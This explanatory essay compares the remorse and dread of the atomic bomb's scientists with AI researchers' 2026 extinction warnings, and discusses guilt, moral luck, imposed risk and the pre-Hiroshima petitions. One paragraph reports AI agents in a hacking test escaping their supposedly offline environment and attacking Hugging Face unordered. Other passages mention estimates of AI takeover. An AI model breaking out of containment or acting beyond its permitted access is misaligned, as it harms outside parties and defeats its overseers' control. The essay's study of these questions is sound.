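# Where the comparison between guilt-stricken atomic scientists and AI researchers breaks down

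## What does the comparison with the atomic scientists claim?

In the months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bombs spoke publicly of their guilt and their fear of what would come next. Some of the researchers who now build artificial intelligence warn that their work could end in human extinction, and journalists, film-makers and some of the researchers themselves compare them to the atomic scientists. In both cases, people with inside knowledge of a powerful technology tell everyone else to be afraid of it. It is harder to say how much follows from this similarity, and the answer depends on which conclusion a person wants to draw.

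### The warnings of September 2026

The latest round of comparisons began on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a large body of text. Both companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Coxon accused both of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote, without giving a probability, that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. That sentence, his most famous, describes what his colleagues think, so it mattered whether any of them would confirm it.

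Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In the same reply, Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

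Nautilus, a science magazine, collected three more statements from the same week. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of "all dying as a result of superintelligence" at about 50%, mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years. Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of surviving. David Krueger, a professor at the Mila research institute in Montreal who once worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was "so SO sorry" to people who were only now learning that AI could kill everyone. He also runs Evitable, a project to inform the public about large-scale harms from AI.

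The five statements make different kinds of claims. Hubinger's figure covers a decade. Irving's has no end date, because he gives a date for the decisive actions but not for the deaths. Thomas gave no odds but said what he would give up to improve them, and Krueger assumed the danger and addressed the audience. The numbers are personal judgements. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, told the BBC that week that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

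Hinton set the pattern for this kind of exit in 2023, when he resigned from Google to speak more freely about the dangers. That year he and hundreds of others, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as part of at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier labs since then. The reaction was new. Current employees agreed with him under their own names, and his thread had more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

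### How the press reached for Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Nautilus opened its article on Coxon with the line about becoming Death that Oppenheimer said had come to him at the first nuclear test, then wrote that AI scientists "seem to be having their own Oppenheimer moment". The magazine noted that his recollection comes from a 1965 television documentary, twenty years after the test. Ordinary readers made the same comparison. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reprinted one reply to Coxon: "We are building the bomb again only this time, it thinks."

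The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" was already in use before Coxon resigned. *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published at the end of July, quotes the director of the film *Oppenheimer* as saying that AI researchers themselves use the phrase to describe the present. If he is right, the comparison did not come only from the press.

Other writers used the comparison differently. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* looked back at what the magazine printed in 1945 and found scientists who warned of catastrophe, officials who promised prosperity and rival powers that would not slow down. It compared two political situations, while Nautilus compared two states of mind, and either comparison could be accurate even if the other is not.

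### The history in outline

In 1938 scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, in which a heavy atom's nucleus splits and releases energy. Physicists soon saw that a bomb was possible in theory, and some who had fled to Britain and America feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. From 1942 the United States Army, with British and Canadian help, ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs.

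Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. In June a group that included the physicists James Franck and Leo Szilard urged military leaders to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Szilard then circulated a petition among Manhattan Project scientists, but it never reached President Truman. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

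Scientists from the project then campaigned publicly for civilian and international control of atomic energy. Historians call this campaign the atomic scientists' movement, and it was strongest from 1945 to 1947. Its best-known publication was *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, which became a bestseller and then a short film. The campaigners got some of what they wanted, but not international control.

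Some of the physicists who worked on the bomb raised the alarm in June 1945, when there was still time to act on their warning. Today's AI researchers most resemble these physicists, whom the usual account of innocent work followed by repentance omits.

### When a difference matters

An argument from analogy starts with something that turned out to be true of a known case. A new case shares some of that case's features, so the arguer concludes that the same thing will be true of the new case.

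The word "some" is the weak point, because no two cases share everything. The useful test is to ask what the conclusion depends on. Somebody who has baked a good loaf in a red tin can expect another from a blue tin, but not from a cold oven, because the bread depends on the temperature and not on the tin's colour. Here, a disanalogy is a difference that weakens a conclusion carried from one case to the other. The same difference can weaken one conclusion and leave another unaffected.

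That is why counting similarities and differences settles very little. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features unique to AI, and they judge the differences more significant. That is a reasonable verdict for their purpose, which was to decide whether governments could control AI as they had controlled the bomb. One difference they list is that AI is general purpose. The same system may help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a poison, so inspectors cannot separate peaceful from military use as they do for uranium. This matters a great deal for inspection but has little to do with whether a researcher should feel guilty. Another difference, that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", is central to the question of guilt, though it hardly affects inspection.

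A difference between the two cases can reverse the conclusion drawn from comparing them. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Kurir's *TRI ZNAKA UPOZORENJA Veštačka inteligencija je stigla do Openhajmerove dileme*, a Serbian newspaper's summary of a Newsweek analysis, reports that the physicist Hans Bethe calculated the risk and found it negligible, and that a formal report later confirmed his result. No such calculation exists for superintelligence. The physicists were reassured because they could use physics to put a bound on the danger, so the fact that their fear was unfounded is no reason to expect the same of the present one. Their case instead shows that AI researchers would need a similar bound, which they don't have.

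The test is hard to apply because it requires knowing which features of the old case produced the result, and there is only one atomic bomb case to study. The public may have listened in 1945 because the scientists were eminent, because two cities lay in ruins, or because the war had just ended. All of these were true at once, so we can't observe what would have happened without one of them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reports the usual objection to such work, that the two technologies are too different, but still favours making the comparison. She answers that many of the works do not need the technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and use them to say precisely where the AI case differs from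 the nuclear one. Others cite old proposals for international control to show that serious people once considered very radical measures.

The remaining use is the most relevant here, because people learned from the differences even though the comparison failed as a template. Several authors asked whether the world could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and many concluded that inspectors would struggle with software that is hard to see and changes quickly. That led some of them to the better question of whether governments could track specialised AI chips instead, since chips are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones.

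This calls for some caution because Hatz included only works that draw on a nuclear case and go on to make recommendations for AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging much with a nuclear case or theory. Her sample will therefore tend to contain people who found the comparison worthwhile. The 43 works are also mostly about treaties, agencies and strategy. Few deal with the scientists, and their feelings are not the subject. Her point about method still applies to the scientists, because it rests on examples of how the reasoning works and not on the size of the sample.

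### Three conclusions that need separate evidence

People who say that AI researchers are like the atomic scientists tend to slide between three claims.

One claim is that AI researchers are guilty in the same way as the atomic scientists. The comparison with Oppenheimer suggests this because he is remembered above all as a man tormented by what he had made. Whether this moral claim is true depends on what a person has done, what harm came of it and what they could have known.

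Another claim, about evidence, is that AI researchers deserve the same hearing as the atomic scientists, because people who understand a technology from the inside should be taken seriously when they say it is dangerous. This depends on whether they really know and whether they have a reason to mislead. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that critics have often dismissed such predictions as a way to advertise the product or attract convenient regulation. Coxon evidently expected the charge, since he wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That rules out one motive for misleading people, but it doesn't show that his forecast is correct.

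Another prediction is that the researchers' dread will have the same effect on the public and on governments as the physicists' dread had after 1945. That effect depends on the audience and the moment at least as much as on the speakers. The prediction need not be hopeful. The Nation uses the 1940s as a warning, because Cold War politics overwhelmed the hopes for international cooperation within months.

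Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. A guilty person may be an excellent witness, for example, and people may ignore an innocent person who tells the truth. So a critic who shows that Hubinger has nothing like Hiroshima to feel guilty about has not yet shown whether he is right about the 10%.

### Remorse, dread and despair

The comparison also mixes up three emotions. Remorse is pain over a wrong one has already done. Dread is fear of a harm still to come, and it can go together with hope of preventing it. Despair is the belief that the harm is coming and that nothing one can do will prevent it. Dread and despair differ in whether the person thinks action could still help, and the odds alone don't decide that. Someone can put the danger at 50% and work hard against it, while someone else can put it at 10% and give up.

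The atomic scientists of late 1945 felt both remorse over two destroyed cities and dread of a possible arms race. The AI researchers' statements of September 2026 are nearly all dread. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", and he suggested a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities, as IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. He ended his thread by appealing to other lab researchers to call for different conditions. He would have no reason to say any of this if he thought the outcome was settled. Thomas's offer to give up his equity for one percentage point is also incompatible with despair, almost by definition, because a person in despair would not believe that such a trade was possible.

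Even the bleakest forecasters usually attach a condition. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about what will follow if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In a series of lectures, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that he also argued for slowing down, probably now. An AI takeover is not the same event as extinction, but Christiano, like Yudkowsky and Soares, combines a grave forecast with practical demands.

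Krueger's "sorry" is the hardest to interpret. It might be an apology for his field, which would bring it close to remorse, or it might express sympathy. Sympathy seems more likely, since he addressed it to people who were "just learning" of the danger.

Much of this doesn't reach readers. Kurir wrote that three Anthropic researchers had said almost the same thing within a few hours, that the end is near. But Coxon had said "could", and Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with survival being much more likely than not. The third, Samuel Marks, wrote that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make such an end less likely.

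## What did the atomic scientists feel guilty about, and can AI researchers share that guilt?

The popular picture of the guilt-stricken atomic scientist comes largely from three remarks Oppenheimer made between October 1945 and the end of 1947. He spoke to President Truman about blood on hands, he called the bomb an evil thing, and he told a lecture audience that physicists had known sin. None of these is a plain confession that he did wrong by helping to kill the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he later denied that the last one was about the dead.

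### What Oppenheimer said

On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer went to see Truman with Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War. Oppenheimer wanted international control of atomic energy, while Truman saw the bomb as a matter of national security. Nobody recorded the meeting. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023), by the historian Bill Black, compares the surviving accounts. The two earliest come from Truman. In a memo of May 1946 he complained of a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and said they had blood on them. That December Truman told the new Atomic Energy Commission that he had answered that the blood was on Truman's hands, and "to let me worry about that".

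The more colourful versions came later. Dean Acheson, who became Truman's Secretary of State, claimed in 1969 that he had been in the room and that Truman had ordered him never to bring "that damn fool" back, but Truman's appointment calendar shows that Acheson was not there. Black also doubts that Truman offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands, a detail missing from both 1946 accounts. A version that 1.7 million people saw on Twitter in 2023 had been translated from English into French and back, with an obscenity added in the process.

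Accounts differ on whether Oppenheimer told Truman that he himself felt guilty. Nuel Davis, a biographer who interviewed Oppenheimer in the 1960s, quotes him as saying "I feel we have blood on our hands". In another version, which a historian got from the physicist Ralph Lapp, Oppenheimer said only that some atomic scientists felt this way. Black finds it easy to imagine that Oppenheimer described his colleagues' feelings and Truman heard a personal confession. The "we" in Davis's version could also have included the generals, the country and Truman himself.

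Three weeks later, in a speech in Philadelphia, Oppenheimer said that he and his colleagues had made something evil "by all standards of the world we grew up in" (*Address to the American Philosophical Society*, 1945). (Nautilus places the "evil thing" remark at Los Alamos in October, but it appears in the transcript of the November recording.) Cho, an editor at the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, quotes the sentence just before this one in a 2026 column on AI and calls it remorse. That reading is hard to defend given the rest of the speech. Oppenheimer went straight on to ask whether science is good for mankind, and he said that scientists must answer with "an unalterable 'yes'". He had begun by saying that it would be a pleasure to share his pride in the physics behind the weapon. He used the word "guilt" once, to describe part of the shadow that would hang over physics if the world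 committed itself to atomic arms.

Most of the speech is about danger and hope. A colleague had advised him not to dwell on the bomb's terrors in case the public turned against science. He refused because he thought playing them down would not help prevent an atomic war. He also saw the new threat as a unique opportunity to change how nations dealt with each other. He came closest to criticising the bombing when he said that the United States had used a weapon of surprise and terror on "an essentially defeated enemy". He had himself helped plan how to drop the bomb for the greatest effect, so he can hardly have said this lightly.

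In a 1947 lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) asked why the bomb troubled physicists when radar did not, although he thought radar had done more to decide the war. He answered that the physics of the bomb came directly from their own laboratories and journals, and that they had suggested the weapon, supported it and in large measure built it. In a crude sense, he said, "the physicists have known sin", and they could not lose that knowledge.

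In a seldom-quoted passage of the same lecture, Oppenheimer took up the idea that scientists should assume responsibility for the fruits of their work. He would not argue against it, but he thought it had always been ineffective and amounted to little more than telling a learned man "to be properly uncomfortable". At worst, he thought, it gave scientists an excuse to intrude on fields they knew nothing about. He said a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity of his science. Time nevertheless reported that he had frankly admitted science's "sense of guilt", a phrase that does not appear in the passage Time quoted.

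In a 1965 television interview, he said he had meant the sin of pride, "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man", rather than the deaths, according to a transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site. CBS News quotes more of the interview, in which he said that nobody who plays a meaningful part in killing over 100,000 people thinks of it with ease. But he said he still believed that they had had "a great cause", and he was not confident that a better course had been open.

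Oppenheimer explained that he meant pride eighteen years after the 1947 lecture, and he may have improved on his original meaning by then. In the lecture, the sentence just before the one about sin describes how the weapons, "as they were in fact used", showed the evil of modern war, so it was reasonable to think he meant the deaths. The sentence before that is about physicists suggesting and supporting the bomb, which fits pride better. He may well have meant both.

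Other evidence about Oppenheimer's guilt is mixed. Warnock (2023), in *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?*, quotes him in 1961 as saying "I carry no weight on my conscience" and that what people did with scientists' work was a problem for governments, though Warnock gives no source. According to a letter in Physics Today, after Hiroshima he was "frequently proud" of his part. But Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, puts violence and the bomb at the centre of Oppenheimer's postwar thinking about science. He was plainly uneasy for twenty years, though he was also proud and never said he should have refused the job.

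### Scientists who felt something else

Quotewise's *Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin* attributes the jibe in its title to John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on the bomb, but doesn't say where or when he made it. Other versions have him say "confess a sin" and "take credit", so the jibe is best treated as a story people told about him. Black suspects that something similar annoyed Truman, who wanted the credit for ending the war and saw a government employee claiming the guilt. The jibe is a fair comment on vanity, but it doesn't show that the guilt is misplaced, since someone can enjoy having mattered and still be answerable for what he did.

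According to Chalmers' *John von Neumann*, von Neumann gave the young physicist Richard Feynman the idea that a scientist need not be responsible for the whole world. Other physicists thought they had something to answer for but disagreed about what it was. In Warnock's account, Freeman Dyson suggested that the sin was having enjoyed the work. Leo Szilard had tried to prevent the bombing, yet in 1949 he published a short story in which the Soviet Union wins a war against the United States and he faces trial as a war criminal.

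Nobody seems to have counted how many of the project's scientists felt guilty. Historians who explain why the scientists campaigned talk mostly about fear. Gwynne's *When Physics Faced the Darkest Part of Reality* quotes Richard Rhodes, who wrote the standard history of the bomb, on a "general sense" among the scientists that someone would use it again unless they told the world how destructive it was. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says they foresaw an endless arms race. Bruce Lewenstein, who studies science communication at Cornell, mentions a group of leaders who felt they had to speak about the morality of the bomb, but adds that they never doubted science was good for society.

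The better-supported account is that most of the atomic scientists went to Washington because they feared another war, and that some also felt guilty about the one that had just ended. Oppenheimer spoke in 1947 of a deep moral trouble that "so many of us" had felt and had tried to get over, so Broad Street Review's *Move over, Dr. Strangelove* goes too far when it calls the guilt-ridden scientist a myth.

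### What guilt can attach to before any harm

An AI researcher who fears the extinction that Hubinger and Irving warn about cannot feel remorse for it, because people feel remorse only for what has already happened, and nobody would survive extinction to feel it. The physicists, by contrast, were alive in August 1945 to think about two ruined cities.

Some smaller harms have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Cho reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 intrusion-related actions in four and a half days. Nobody had ordered the break-in and it killed no one, but the people who built and tested those agents have something to regret.

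The British philosopher Bernard Williams called what they might feel agent-regret. It requires no wrongdoing, only that one's own action led to the harm. In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, he imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any bystander will be sorry that it happened, but the driver will feel something more, because he was the one driving. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, yet they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly. Oppenheimer's remarks in 1965 are close to a textbook case, since he thought the cause was great and still could not think of the deaths with ease. But agent-regret requires the harm to have happened, so AI researchers can't feel it about an extinction that hasn't occurred.

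Moral luck, the larger subject of Williams's essay, is more useful here. It is the apparent fact that people deserve more or less blame because of things they did not control. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who replied to Williams in an essay with the same title, gave the example of a driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only for a little carelessness, although he behaved in the same way. Similarly, if Japan had surrendered in early July 1945, before the first test, the physicists would have done nearly the same work with the same intentions and killed nobody.

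Philosophers disagree about such cases. Some accept that results change how guilty a person is. On that view, AI researchers have nothing like the physicists' guilt so far, and whether they ever will depends on luck. Others say that both drivers are equally to blame and that the accident only makes us notice one of them. If that is right, a researcher who takes a reckless gamble is already as guilty as he would be if it went wrong.

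In another of Williams's examples, a painter loosely based on Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. He can't know whether he will become a great artist, and Williams thought that only success could justify the choice to him afterwards. Even if he succeeds, his family might have a complaint. An AI company that builds a dangerous technology in the hope of curing diseases is also counting on success to justify its choice, but far more people are in the family's position.

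That complaint raises the question of whether putting people at risk wrongs them when the harm never comes. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man has wronged him. One explanation is that he treated another person's life as something he was free to gamble with. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues instead that imposing a risk takes away some of a person's safe options, much as a hidden mine makes a field unsafe to cross whether or not anyone steps on it.

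The main argument against treating every imposed risk as a wrong is that the stranger wakes up exactly as he would have anyway, so it is hard to say what he has lost. It would also rule out most everyday activity, since even driving to work puts other people at some small risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people have a right not to be put in danger, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the people exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition because most of us both impose the risk and benefit from the roads.

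AI passes less easily. A few companies create the danger and nobody else agreed to it, though AI's defenders can point to large benefits for everybody, perhaps including cures for diseases that would otherwise kill the people now at risk. The size of the risk also matters, since no one would put up with roads that had a 10% chance of killing the whole population within a decade. Even if superintelligence turns out to be impossible and the danger was never real, that doesn't excuse a researcher who believes in it now. Whether people are reckless depends on what they believe at the time, so the man with the revolver would be no better if the cartridge turned out to be a dud.

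So AI researchers can already be guilty of recklessness, which is a different charge from killing and, on most views, a lesser one. They can also share the sin that Oppenheimer described in 1965, of thinking one knows what is good for mankind and setting out to change history accordingly. That sin requires no deaths. If his explanation was honest, his remark that physicists had "known sin" applies to AI researchers better than his remark about having blood on his hands.

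### One in a million

Rough numbers help to show how large the recklessness might be. Suppose that one person's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is

0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200.

The expected number of deaths is an average, not a forecast. If a million worlds each contained such a person, the added risk would, on average, kill everyone in one world and no one in the rest. The estimate leaves out people who would have been born later, and it assumes that nobody else would have done the same work. By the same calculation, a person would have to add a risk of about 12 in a million for the expected deaths to reach the 100,000 that Oppenheimer spoke of.

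People will disagree about whether it is fair to call the person responsible for 8,200 deaths. Someone who thinks only about consequences will say that creating the risk is much the same as causing those deaths, and that people underrate it because they can't picture one in a million. Others will object that no particular person has died or probably ever will, whereas a surgeon who carelessly kills a patient can think of the patient's name and family. But that objection is about how to feel, and it isn't a reason to ignore the number when deciding what to do next.

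Whether a researcher's work raises or lowers the risk of extinction is harder to establish than the size of the change. Somebody who does safety research may lower the risk by one in a million, which by the same calculation saves 8,200 expected lives. Real jobs often do some of both. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. This could lower the risk by 3 in a million because the models misbehave less, but also raise it by 2 in a million because a more reliable model sells better and the company can spend the money on building a stronger one sooner. On balance she saves 8,200 expected lives, but if the two figures were swapped, her work would cause 8,200 expected deaths.

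All of these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well enough to tell the two cases apart. An AI safety researcher may therefore not know whether to feel guilty or proud, whereas the physicists knew their work had helped produce the bomb, whatever they thought of the result.

### Confessing while continuing

After August 1945, the physicists could not bring back the dead, but they could refuse to build the next weapon. Nautilus recounts that in 1949 Oppenheimer fiercely opposed the hydrogen bomb as a weapon of genocide. His choice was closer than the bombing of Hiroshima to what AI researchers face, because the hydrogen bomb did not yet exist. The physicists had also faced a choice before the bombing. Fear of a German bomb had driven much of their work, yet Warnock observes that the scientists at Los Alamos worked just as hard after Germany surrendered in May 1945. If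 they had anything to feel remorse for apart from the deaths themselves, it was probably continuing to work on the bomb during those last three months.

AI researchers are still in the equivalent of those months. Anyone who says the work could kill everybody can still stop doing it, so a confession is much harder to accept from someone who carries on. Either he doesn't mean it or he has a reason that he ought to explain. Coxon did stop. He had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and he wrote that the companies carry on because they are in a race and have not truly taken in what is at stake. Krueger had already left Google DeepMind for a university when he apologised.

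The people who agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs can argue that somebody will be training powerful models next year, and that it is better if some of those involved are frightened of the models. Hubinger and Thomas, who both work on safety, said that the danger was real but not that they were doing wrong, and anyone who believes his work lowers the danger has no wrongdoing to confess. If a safety researcher does save 8,200 expected lives, resigning to avoid feeling guilty would be selfish.

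This is a good argument if its premise is true, but the person who relies on it is badly placed to check it. She likes her colleagues, finds the work interesting and is paid for it, so she has strong reasons to want the answer to be "stay". Her presence may also reassure outsiders that the company has the problem under control. But Hubinger himself wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best" but is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. One could read that as a reason for more people like him to be there, or as a reason to stop building until somebody is on track.

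People who feel guilty and stay anyway also have a defence. In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a politician may sometimes have to do a real wrong to prevent something worse, and that a good one will feel guilty and won't explain it away. A researcher could say the same about helping a company she thinks is risking other people's lives. But Walzer's politician has to be right that the wrong is necessary, and his guilt ought to involve some sacrifice. If the researcher sacrifices nothing and changes nothing, her guilt begins to look like the proper discomfort that Oppenheimer made fun of in 1947.

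A researcher who stays could make the claim that her presence lowers the risk easier to believe by saying in advance what would make her leave. She might name the release of a model against the safety team's advice, or a year in which methods for controlling models fell further behind what the models could do. This wouldn't prove the claim, but it would let other people hold her to her commitment. The argument is weakest for those who do the job that Coxon left. Someone who trains more capable models and also believes Hubinger's figure has no safety research of her own to weigh against the risk, and has to hope that the company as a whole does more good than harm.

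## How much harder is it to be believed before the harm has happened?

After 6 August 1945, nobody had to take the atomic scientists' word for what their bomb could do. One aircraft had destroyed a city with one bomb, and when a physicist warned an audience that the next war would be far worse, they had all read about Hiroshima in the newspaper. But the scientists also said that other countries would soon have the bomb, that there was no defence against it and that nations would have to control it together. Hiroshima hadn't proved these predictions, and people listened to them partly because the same scientists had just been right about something that sounded equally far-fetched.

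AI researchers who warn of extinction have nothing like the 1945 bombing to point to, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to convince. The comparison with the atomic scientists may still be less discouraging than it looks, because the way their early warnings failed doesn't fit well with the idea that nobody believes such a warning until the harm arrives. Some of them had been warning governments for more than a year before the bombing.

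### The warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the Manhattan Project in the autumn of 1943, after escaping occupied Denmark. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he was immediately convinced that a bomb might be only months away. Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, while the three countries were still allies, so that they could negotiate joint control before an arms race began.

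Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944. The president of the Royal Society had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would not get through to a Prime Minister busy preparing for D-Day, and Churchill hardly let Bohr explain his idea. Roosevelt was much friendlier on 26 August and promised to take the idea up with Churchill. In September the two leaders signed a short note about "tube alloys", the code name for the bomb project. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

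Both men took the bomb seriously when they rejected the idea. The same note says they might use the bomb against Japan once it was ready. Szilard met a similar response the following spring. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 and got Einstein to ask the President to see him. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then went to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, Byrnes believed in the bomb's power and wanted it because he thought it would make the Russians "more manageable".

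By then the scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had solved most of their main problems and had time to think about the postwar world. Seven of them wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June. They described themselves as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", much as some AI researchers do now. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States the trust it needed for an agreement to ban such weapons. They proposed instead a demonstration on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, which would have proved the bomb's power without killing anyone.

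Five days later, the government's scientific advisers, who included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, disagreed. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, agreed with them on 21 June, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information.

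*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), circulated in July, asked Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. This was a narrower request than people often remember, since it did not rule out using the bomb. Szilard also warned that the first nation to use it might be "opening the door to an era of devastation".

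Writers disagree about how many people signed Szilard's July 1945 petition. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, recalled Szilard telling him 67, and an edition of Szilard's papers gives 68. Gest, who had signed a companion petition at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, went through the archive file for *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* and also counted 67 for Chicago. The best figure for Chicago is 70, because a full list of the signers there has 70 names, including Szilard's, and the National Archives gave the same number when it exhibited the petition. Gest found about 152 names on three related petitions, so "about 150" is right for the three combined.

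Gest also traced how officials kept the petition from Truman. Compton passed it to a colonel, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. It did not reach the Secretary of War's office until 1 August, and an assistant there put it in the secret file. The War Department later explained in a memorandum that the proper authorities had already settled the question.

In the same month Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, asked his scientists which of five courses they preferred. About 250 people worked under him and 150 of them voted, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these totals:

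| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
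| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

These numbers can be used to support opposing conclusions. The colonel who had handled the petition added the first two rows together and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. Szilard's sympathisers add the second and third and get 72% for a demonstration first. Both totals include the second option, "a military demonstration in Japan", which could mean an explosion over empty land or over a naval base. Only 13% wanted no military use at all, so the scientists were not united against the bomb, but just 15% chose the course closest to what the government did three weeks later.

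### Lack of proof or lack of an audience

All these warnings failed, and all were secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) notes that the Franck Report first appeared in public on 1 May 1946. The Bulletin printed the poll in 1948, and the petition stayed classified until 1958. In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) wrote that secrecy had "prevented public knowledge and open discussion". Einstein had suggested bypassing the governments and writing to scientists they knew in other countries, but Bohr thought they should keep to the wartime rules.

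Nobody knows whether the public would have believed the physicists in June 1945. Readers might have taken the Franck Report for science fiction, or they might have written to Congress in large numbers. Historians can't separate the effect of having no proof from the effect of having no audience, because the scientists gained public proof and a public audience at the same time, in August 1945.

The few people who heard the warnings mostly accepted the physics and disagreed about the politics. Bohr thought the bomb made it urgent to confide in Stalin, and Churchill drew the opposite conclusion. This is discouraging for AI researchers in a different way, because officials may one day believe everything the researchers say about the technology and conclude that their own country should get it first.

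The argument over the hydrogen bomb went the same way, even though Hiroshima had by then shown that the physicists knew what they were talking about. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US government had to decide whether to develop the "Super", a bomb powered by fusing light atoms. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, expected it to obliterate 100 or more square miles. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the commission's advisory panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October.

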